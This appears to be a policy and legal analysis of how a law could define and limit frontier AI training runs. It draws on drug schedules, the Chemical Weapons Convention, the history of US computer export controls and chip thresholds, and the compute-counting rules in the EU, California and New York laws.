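| Purpose | Good: developers know their own purposes | Hard: others must infer them | Close if the purpose is what makes the act dangerous | Good | The purpose itself, from messages, contracts and conduct |

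A list cannot include a model that nobody has trained yet, so it is a poor way to ban future training. It could work for a narrower offence, such as further training of certain published models, but it would still lag, as the federal drug schedules did in *United States v. Demott*, a 2018 appeal. The defendants dealt in two drugs that were not yet on the schedules, so prosecutors had to rely on the Analogue Act, whose broad standard covered the period before the government added both drugs.

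Numerical limits give clearer notice than standards. For a few years in the 1990s, Montana had no daytime speed limit for cars and instead required drivers to keep to a speed that was "reasonable and proper". An officer ticketed a man for driving at 85 miles an hour, and in 1998 the state's highest court held the law too vague to enforce. The legislature brought back numerical limits the next year. Export law has also used numerical limits for computers. If a law set such a limit for training runs, a developer's own plans would be good evidence that it knew a run would exceed the limit, because a company that has reserved the chips and fixed the size of the model can hardly claim not to have expected the total.

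A standard leaves part of the definition for a court to settle when it hears a case. This works for car accidents because there are thousands of them, and drivers can learn from the decisions what "reasonable" means. Only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, so precedents would accumulate slowly, and the first might come only after the event the law was supposed to prevent.

California legislators tried to combine a number with a standard in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) traces the bill's history. An early version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and also any model trained with enough computation that one could "reasonably" expect it to perform as well as a 10²⁶-operation model from 2024. The second clause worked roughly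 as the Analogue Act does for drugs, and would have kept the bill from becoming outdated as training grew more efficient. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped that clause and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. The final version was easier for developers to apply, but it would not have covered an equally capable model that cost less to train.

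### Prohibiting a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best-developed definition by purpose. Chlorine disinfects drinking water and has also killed soldiers, so a treaty that banned the substance would have been absurd, and one that ignored it would have left out a notorious weapon. The treaty's solution, which diplomats call the general purpose criterion, is to make prohibition the default. Under Article II, which the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the treaty, publishes, every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it meets two conditions:

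1. Its holder intends it for a permitted purpose. These include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.
2. Its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose.

The first condition concerns intent, but an inspector can check the second against tanks and invoices. A waterworks may store chlorine, but if it holds fifty times what its customers could need, its stated purpose is not enough to exempt the stock. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* points out that the definition also covers poisons not yet invented, because it does not depend on a chemical's name.

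Inspectors could not visit every factory that handles something poisonous, so the treaty also has three lists, or schedules, of named chemicals. Its drafters chose these for their toxicity, their history as weapons and their commercial uses, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, published by NACWC, India's authority for the treaty. The schedules determine which chemicals get particular verification measures, not which chemicals are weapons. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that even an unlisted chemical is a weapon if somebody intends to use it as one. An out-of-date schedule therefore weakens inspection, but new chemical weapons are still illegal.

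The criterion can catch too much when legislators turn it into criminal law. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors charged a woman under the American version for spreading chemicals on a doorknob, a car door and a letterbox to injure her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The woman's conduct fit the literal definition because revenge is not a permitted purpose, but the Supreme Court would not assume that Congress had meant to treat a local assault as a chemical weapons offence.

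A computing law could copy this arrangement by prohibiting all training above some modest scale unless the developer intends it for a permitted purpose, and the amount of computation and kind of data are consistent with that purpose. A hospital that said it was training a model to read scans, but used 10²⁶ operations and most of the text on the internet, would fail the second condition. Inspectors could use a schedule of particular model types or facilities to decide where to look first.

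The analogy is weaker for the companies that worry legislators most. People who make chemical weapons want to hurt somebody, while developers of frontier models mostly want to sell a product or cure diseases, and the fear is that they will cause a disaster anyway. Their purposes would look acceptable under a treaty of this kind. The second condition wouldn't restrain them much either, because a general-purpose model can use almost any quantity of computation for legitimate reasons. A purpose test would work better against a gang that retrains a model to attack power grids.

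A legislature could instead prohibit work done for the purpose of building a more capable AI system. That purpose would often be easy to prove, since companies announce it to investors, but the ban would cover a great deal of ordinary product development. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, had a main definition that identified models of concern by what they could do, regardless of their providers' intentions or safeguards, as Cavello and colleagues note. The order used this definition for reporting duties. A criminal ban on the same basis would still need a rule about what the developer had to know.

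### Who may refine the definition

Whatever form the drafter chooses, the definition will probably need revising. Bullock and colleagues observe that agencies can do this faster than legislatures and often have more technical expertise. But a regulation generally cannot override the definition in a statute, so how far an agency can revise it depends largely on how much room the statute leaves.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the U.S. Supreme Court ended judges' deference to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which leaves agencies less room to interpret them. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, but they may still consult the agency's view, particularly if the agency adopted it when the law was new and has kept to it since. According to *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026), how much weight that view should carry remains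 unsettled.

Suppose Congress banned "frontier training" above some number of operations, and an agency announced that computation spent on failed experiments did not count toward the total. A developer who relied on the announcement could not be sure that a court would agree. The end of deference limits agencies, and it also makes their guidance less useful to the companies that follow it.

Under *Loper Bright*, Congress may still expressly give an agency authority to define a term, and the decision cites existing examples. One law requires companies to report nuclear defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation. When Congress delegates in this way, a court checks that the agency stayed within its authority and gave proper reasons. Cavello and colleagues' handbook therefore overstates the decision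 when it tells legislators that they "can no longer confer" the task of getting definitions right "to executive agencies".

An AI statute could use the same wording for "frontier training run". Congress would have to be explicit, because courts also demand clear authorization before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. LawAI, a research institute, thinks defining "frontier AI" could sometimes be such a matter. Congress can delegate even when violations carry criminal penalties. It has long let the attorney general add drugs to the federal schedules, and in *Touby v. United States* (1991) the Supreme Court upheld a power to add them temporarily at short notice.

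AI laws and bills differ in who can update their definitions and thresholds. The European Commission can itself amend the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, according to the Center for Data Innovation. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. SB 1047 would have let an agency replace the operation count from 2027, while the $100 million minimum stayed fixed in the statute. If the agency had not acted by then, the original count would have remained in force.

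Frequent revision can disrupt developers' work, because a large training run can last for months and might exceed a new limit before it finishes, even if it was legal when it started. The US Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal when they did them, but it does not stop a new rule from applying to what they do afterward. Regulators who change the limit should therefore specify whether runs already under way may continue.

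## Choose a number and keep it current: the record of computer export controls

Export officials have been revising numerical limits on computers since the Cold War. Western governments did not want to help the Soviet Union design nuclear weapons or break codes, so they required companies to get a licence before selling it a powerful computer. Officials nearly always defined "powerful" with a number. These rules control the sale of machines rather than what their owners compute, and a licence is milder than a ban. But drafting them is much like drafting a limit on training, because officials must choose a quantity to measure, set a number, and revise both as technology changes.

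### Counting theoretical operations

During the Cold War the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through a committee called CoCom. By the 1980s it limited computers partly by their "processing data rate", which was roughly how many bits of instructions and data a processor handled each second. In 1991 the US Commerce Department switched to composite theoretical performance (CTP). Its unit was a million theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In outline, an exporter calculated it in three steps:

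1. For each processor, work out the largest number of operations it could perform in a second, in millions.
2. Multiply by 1/3 + b/96, where b is the number of bits in each number the processor handles. A 64-bit operation therefore counts in full, and a 32-bit operation counts as two-thirds.
3. Add the processors together. If they share a memory, count the fastest in full and each of the others at 75 per cent.

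Four 64-bit processors that share a memory, each capable of 1,000 million operations a second, would score 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250 MTOPS.

An exporter could do this without switching the computer on. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, says in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) that a rating has to be a single number that is easy to calculate, independent of software, and open to government audit. CTP was designed to meet those needs, so it did well on foresight and inspection. But CTP is a theoretical peak, which is a poor guide to how fast a computer does useful work.

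### When a limit can work

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US government, set out two conditions for a viable limit. Important military uses must need more computing power than the limit allows, because otherwise the control protects nothing. Governments must also be able to control the machines above the limit, and they can hardly control small, cheap computers that many firms make and dealers sell by the thousand.

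A viable export limit has to lie between the performance of the best machines that governments cannot control and the performance that an important military use requires. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues estimated that the best uncontrollable machines ran at 4,000 to 5,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and expected them to reach 7,000 by 1997. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, many American military programs ran either at about 7,000 MTOPS or at 10,000 and above. A limit of 7,000 would therefore have restricted the computers needed for the second group of programs but not the first.

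*C* rises every year as ordinary computers improve. For any particular use, *M* stays the same, or falls as programmers find better methods. Officials can raise the limit along with *C* for a while, but once *C* passes *M*, no limit can keep that use under control.

The follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), added a third premise, that some country of concern must have the scientific and military skill to exploit the machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reported that the executive branch had not identified how specific countries might use such computers, or at what performance levels, except for nuclear weapons. Officials therefore chose limits with a fair idea of *C* but only a vague idea of *M*.

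### The limit follows the market

In January 1996 the Clinton administration began sorting countries into four tiers. Sales to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence, while tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India and Israel were among the 50 countries in tier 3, where sales above these levels needed a licence:

| Announced | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
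|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 6,500 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 12,500 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years. It had risen nearly a thousandfold since 1993, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). Limits for other buyers also rose. *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of a Commerce Department report, records that the August 2000 changes raised the tier 2 limit from 33,000 to 45,000 MTOPS.

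Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer released in August 1999, shows why the government kept raising the limit. Apple put the theoretical peak of its fastest chip at four billion operations a second. These were 32-bit operations, so the outline above gives roughly 4,000 × 2/3, or 2,667 MTOPS. The increase announced in July had not fully taken effect, and a 1998 law still required exporters to notify the government before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If one of the reviewing agencies objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. Apple ran an advertisement about the restriction that showed tanks surrounding the computer.

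Officials chose the new limits by looking at what computer makers were about to sell. In 2000 they expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit at 28,000. They justified the figure of 190,000 by predicting that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be common in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies that the president's report had named as makers of these servers and found that only Unisys was producing one, so the limit had moved ahead of the market it had previously followed. Commerce had relied largely on what the industry told it.

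### What the auditors found

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective. The rules rated each machine separately, but buyers could connect many ordinary computers into a cluster and run one large problem on all of them. Clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the licence threshold for a single machine was 28,000. Clustering added only 10 to 30 per cent to the cost of the computers. One cluster that GAO pictured was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

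By the viability test, this was close to fatal. A study that GAO cited listed 172 military applications that had run on computers rated at up to 28,000 MTOPS. If clusters had pushed *C* to 70,000, no limit could protect any of them, except those that a cluster could not handle. Some problems do not divide into parts that separate computers can work on at once, and some battlefield uses need answers too quickly. (The 172 are also only a rough guide to *M*, because a program that ran on a fast machine might have managed on a slower one.)

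MTOPS was also a bad measure of single machines. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. Experts who met in 1997 had already found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. By 2000 government and industry specialists agreed that the measure was invalid, and Commerce's technical advisers had looked at three replacements:

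- Counting processors would have been simpler, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor.
- A ratio based on power consumption gave different results for equally fast computers in different-sized boxes.
- A standard speed test, Linpack, gave results that changed with the operating system. Industry representatives also warned that designers could get around any test once the government had chosen it.

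None of the three would have dealt with clusters.

The auditors also criticized the evidence offered for raising the limit. A 1998 law required the president to justify each new limit to Congress by reporting on foreign supply, all the military uses the change would affect, and the consequences for national security. The August 2000 report covered 22 of the 172 military uses. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the next increase was also inadequately justified, and the 2002 audit found the same of the one after that.

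Government departments disagreed about where *C* was. In 2002 the State Department told GAO that clustering had already made it impossible to control powerful computers effectively, but a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had concluded that a cluster could not match a stand-alone machine. GAO noted that the higher limit would let countries of concern buy computers they had struggled to build. If Defense was right, the United States had given those countries access to computing capability that they could not get from clusters.

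### A new formula in 2006

In April 2006 the United States replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) announced. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of exporting countries that succeeded CoCom, had agreed on the change the previous December. The formula is

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

where R is the peak number of 64-bit floating-point additions and multiplications that a processor can perform in a second, in trillions. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), and the first limit was 0.75 WT.

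The weights corrected a mistake in CTP, which had greatly overrated machines built from ordinary processors compared with true vector supercomputers. The vector machines came much closer to their theoretical peak on the programs that worried officials. CTP had also become so complicated that experts sometimes disagreed on a computer's rating even with the manufacturer's confidential data. Under APP, the part of the Power Mac G4 that had caused the trouble would not have counted, because it handled only 32-bit numbers. The rest of the chip would have scored about 0.0003 WT, some 2,500 times below the limit.

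APP did not solve the problem of clusters. Exporters add up the processors in a computer only if specially designed hardware connects them, and a standard network such as Ethernet does not count. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives an example of each case, using processors of the same speed. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 4,096 processors is rated at 6.39 WT. A cluster of four-processor servers is rated at 0.00624 WT however many servers it has, so a cluster of 1,024 servers has as many processors as the Cray but about a thousandth of its rating.

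This is absurd as a measure of computing power, but the viability test helps explain it. Anyone could buy Ethernet equipment, so officials stopped trying to control it and kept the controls on vector processors and special networks, which only a few companies sold. The number still needed updating, and by 2023 it had risen to 70 WT.

APP was useless for AI, however. Neural networks do not need 64-bit precision, and developers mostly train them with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero under APP, no matter how well it runs AI.

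### AI chips and products made to fit the rule

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip fell under the new rule if it met both of these conditions:

1. Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
2. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, scored 4,992 on the first measure and reached 600 gigabytes a second on the second. Within about a month Nvidia had announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no licence. In 2023 Nvidia did the same with its next chip, the H100, selling the modified version as the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

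Nvidia broke no law by doing this. An exact limit lets a company know what it may sell, which is the notice courts want from a criminal law, but it also lets the company design a product just below the limit. That was easy here because the rule covered only products that met both conditions, so Nvidia had to avoid only one. It chose the change that affected its customers less.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange condition. It kept the product of speed and bit length, now called total processing performance (TPP), and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

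Multiplying by bit length makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of 4,992. Where the products differ, the highest one counts. Density is there because a buyer might otherwise replace one large chip with several small ones, each under the TPP limit. The rule has two tiers for data-centre chips:

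- The stricter tier covers a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower tier covers a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Three Nvidia chips show how this works. The H20 is one that Nvidia designed for China after the change.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP (previous column × 16) | Area, mm² | Density | Tier |
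|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Stricter, on both criteria |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Stricter, on both criteria |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Neither |

The H20 falls short of the lower tier's first criterion by 32 points of TPP and of the second by 0.3 in density. The A800 and H800 are as fast as the chips they were based on, so the new rule covered both.

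It also covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that most buyers wanted for playing games. The card's TPP of about 5,300 put it in the stricter tier, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese gamers a slightly slower version with a TPP of about 4,700.

The H20 also showed that TPP, like MTOPS before it, leaves out memory. When a trained model writes text, the chip often spends more time fetching the model's weights from memory than calculating, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China after all, citing the chip's memory and interconnect speeds. That summer the government agreed to grant licences.

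### The control on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls from chips to trained models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, covered the weights of certain advanced "closed" models, whose developers do not publish the weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the control would at first apply to models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Developers would have needed authorization to send the weights to a broad set of countries.

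The rule exempted any closed model less powerful than the best model whose weights were already public. This follows the logic of the viability test, since a model that anyone can download cannot be controlled. The exemption would also have raised the effective limit as *C* rose, without an official having to act.

Nobody found out whether this would work, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed the rule in November 2026, and the entry for model weights came off the control list, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

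The repeal did raise a drafting problem. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China had needed a licence for advanced chips even if it received them in another country. The AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into a new provision. When the government stopped enforcing the rule, exporters could reasonably ask whether the requirement still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May 2026 guidance that these companies still needed a licence. A rule that incorporates an earlier requirement should therefore specify what happens to that requirement if the rule is repealed or no longer enforced.

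### Sales to China in late 2026

The United States now allows some chip sales to China that it used to refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences for chips like Nvidia's H200. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, this applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. President Trump had announced that the government would take a 25 per cent fee. Other conditions include customer checks, third-party testing and a 50 per cent cap on volume.

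These limits correct one fault in the 2023 rule by including memory bandwidth, but the numbers appear to have been chosen to fit existing products. AMD's MI325X, which Trump had named along with the H200 as a chip that could be sold, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, and both limits are just above those figures. The H200's TPP of 15,824 is more than three times the level at which the stricter tier begins. Chips had not changed enough to explain that gap, which arose because the government had changed its mind about what China should have.

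A Chinese company that could not import chips could still rent time on them in a data centre abroad. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed this gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows that they will go to a data centre giving companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, "a significant volume of computing power". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that somebody will pass them on. US-headquartered companies in those countries are exempt if the seller files reports.

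Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, so 759 H100s are enough. These chips would need more than four years at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule counts the chips in one data centre or in several "linked" ones, meaning centres that share work and data as one. Officials thus add up machines connected by networks, which the 2006 formula left out. They can do so because data centres are large and have owners whom officials can ask about customers. Much of the rule's reach now depends on how "linked" is defined. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting to the government on the threshold and on how the rule adds chips together.

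Commerce put the rule into force without first asking for public comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule refers to "SI semiconductors" because an executive order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name did not bring any more chips under control, because the definition of a restricted chip depends on numbers.

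### Stale numbers and wrong quantities

Some of these revisions only moved a line, while others changed what officials were measuring.

| Revision | What changed | Problem that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Increases of 1996 to 2002 | The number | Bad ranking of machines; clusters |
| MTOPS to APP, 2006 | The quantity | Ordinary clusters, deliberately left out |
| TPP and density, 2023 | The quantity | Memory speed; rented chips |
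| Limits for H200-class chips, January 2026 | The number, plus memory speed | Rented chips |
| Limit on remote access, November 2026 | What officials add up: a data centre's chips instead of one chip | Deciding which centres are linked |

A drafter can rank some familiar machines by the quantity a rule measures to see whether the rule needs a new limit or a new quantity. If the ranking matches the danger and the limit is merely too low, a new limit is enough. MTOPS ranked machines badly. A limit high enough to exempt every harmless desktop could also have exempted a more useful vector supercomputer, so no limit would have been right. The power to revise a definition should therefore cover the quantity measured as well as the limit. An agency that could change only the limit could have made every increase between 1996 and 2002, but not the corrections of 2006 or 2023.

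Raising a limit can also defeat its original purpose. A weapons calculation that needed 10,000 MTOPS in 1995 needed no more in 2002, so a limit of 190,000 allowed computers that could run it to be exported without a licence. Experts whom the auditors consulted in 2000 suggested tying the limit to a public list of the world's 500 fastest computers. That would have kept the number of licences fairly steady, but the limit would have risen every year even if the danger had not receded. Congress tried to prevent such increases by requiring evidence for each one, but presidents raised the limits on inadequate evidence. A better statute would keep the old limit in force until the president provided adequate evidence for raising it.

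A limit can also be judged by how much performance a chip must lose to comply with it. The A800 had a third less data-exchange speed than the A100 but the same computing speed, so the 2022 limit was weak. The H20 had 85 per cent less computing speed than the H100, so the 2023 limit was much stronger, at least for training. Drafters can check a limit's strength before a rule takes effect by asking chip engineers to describe the best product that would still be legal.

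## Define frontier training by counting operations

Export limits on chips mostly concern speed, while a compute threshold usually limits the total number of operations in one model's training. Specialists sometimes confuse the two. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, describes compute thresholds as measured in operations per second, but the thresholds it lists are total operations.

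### Estimating the size of a run

Developers can estimate the total from the design of the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, every weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, which gives

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the total number of operations, P is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens in the training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it published in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion weights, so the total is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

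The total can also be estimated from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is a chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. An Nvidia H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of them perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ in 29 days. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs about $140 million.

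The two methods should roughly agree. Meta reported using 30.84 million H100 chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. At 40 per cent utilisation, that comes to 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, 16 per cent more than the estimate from the model's design.

Counting the wrong weights can cause larger errors. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Putting all the weights into the formula gives 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The correct calculation uses only the active weights and gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out both methods, therefore recommend the short formula only for "dense" models, which use every weight for every token.

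Even a twofold error in a chip's assumed speed can change whether a training run appears legal. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that assumes the chip can skip half the weights because they are zero. Developers rarely train models that way, and without the skipping the speed is half as high. Suppose an inspector learns that a company ran 60,000 H100s for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The listed speed gives a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which would break a limit of 10²⁶, but the realistic total is only 6.2 × 10²⁵.

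The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 per cent. A company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the EU's threshold. This uncertainty does little harm under a reporting duty, because a company near the threshold can notify the Commission anyway. A criminal ban would need to specify whose estimate counts. It could also require detailed logs once a run reaches, say, half the prohibited total, so that a court would not have to estimate a borderline run's operations from the number of chips.

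### What each law counts

The formulas do not specify which computations count towards a model's total. Developers run experiments and abandon some of them. They use existing models to write synthetic data for training new ones. After the main training, they usually apply fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to favour whatever scored well. The main laws treat these computations differently.

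| | US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | EU AI Act, with the 2025 guidelines | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Effect of crossing it | Reports to the government | Presumed "systemic risk", with duties to assess and reduce it | Transparency duties, and more for large companies | Much the same as California |
| Failed runs and experiments | Not specified | Left out if they helped only by teaching people something | Not specified, but starting a run meant to cross the line is enough | Not specified |
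| Synthetic data | Not specified | Counted unless the data are public | Not specified | Not specified |
| Reinforcement learning | Not specified | Counted | Counted | Counted as later training |
| Changing another company's model | Not specified | New duties above a third of the original computation | Duties only for a developer that itself uses 10²⁶ | No duties for companies that only build on others' models |

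The order set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that it also covered computing clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast enough networks. A cluster at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days at full utilisation.

If a law doesn't specify whether to count the operations used to generate synthetic data, the total for a training run can be very uncertain. Suppose a model with 400 billion weights writes text to train a model with 30 billion, and the developer keeps one passage in ten. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, so producing each token kept takes 10 × 2 × 400 billion, or 8 trillion, operations. Training the smaller model on that token takes only 6 × 30 billion, or 0.18 trillion. Including the writing would make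 the total about 45 times as high.

The Commission counts the operations used to generate training text, including passages the developer discards, because the developer had to produce them all to select the best. It makes an exception for generated text that anyone can obtain, since it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. It also excludes safety testing, the training of "reward models" that score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and experiments that improve a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". This last exclusion may soon become unclear, because if AI agents run the experiments and apply the results themselves, the lessons are no longer learnt only by humans, and the Commission would have to decide whether to count the experiments.

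A count of operations alone would also catch large weather simulations, so each of these laws adds a description of the model. California and New York cover only "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and which can be adapted to many tasks. The EU covers "general-purpose" models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. But a model trained only to transcribe speech does not qualify, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, because its abilities are too narrow. The numerical test therefore still relies on a standard that requires judgment, much like "reasonable" in a driving law. The Commission concluded that it could not feasibly list the necessary abilities precisely.

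The EU's higher threshold of 10²⁵ operations is only a presumption. A company must estimate its total before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. It may then argue that the model's abilities do not match those of the most advanced models, but it has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission considers the case. Citing safeguards is not enough, because the Commission regards them as ways to manage a risk that still exists. The Commission can also designate a model that used fewer operations if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

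California's law has no such procedure for arguing about abilities. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model and "has used, or intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer that abandons a run halfway is still covered if it had planned to exceed the threshold. A small company that fine-tunes someone else's large model is probably not covered, because it has not used that much computing power itself.

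New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it counts operations from both the original training and later training, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It does not cover companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature's 2025 version also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The amended definition follows California's, which has no separate rule for these models.

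Under the European rule, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The Commission chose a ratio because training on a given amount of data takes more operations on a bigger model, so a fixed number would treat modifiers of large and small models differently. SB 1047, the Californian bill vetoed in 2024, used a fixed number. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows that fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, provided it cost more than $10 million. For an original model of 10²⁶ operations, the two rules set nearly the same computation threshold.

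### A limit that prohibits

None of these laws makes it illegal to train a model above its threshold. In *SB 1047*, its 2024 analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that even this bill "does not ban the creation and use of AI above a certain compute threshold". Proposals for an international agreement go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which specify numbers. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, published the strictest of the four in 2025. The other three have Al Ramiah, Miotti and Aguirre as their first authors.

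| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²⁴ for training, 10²³ for further training of an existing model | 10²² |
| Al Ramiah | 10²⁵ | No threshold given |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |

The limits on training differ by a factor of a thousand, so drafters who want a ban are far from agreeing on where the danger starts. MIRI's limit would have prohibited Llama 3.1 405B, which used 38 times as many operations as the limit allows, and DeepSeek's V3, which used three times as many. It would also affect many more people than the laws above. At $2 an hour for an H100 and 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $1.4 million, which a start-up or a well-funded university laboratory could pay. A run of 10²² costs about $14,000.

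MIRI's monitoring would cover some models that are small by current standards. The Commission's guidelines list eight widely used models, with between 600 million and 3.8 billion weights, to justify their threshold of 10²³ operations. Training these models took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations. All eight would be legal under the MIRI draft, but their developers would have to accept monitoring.

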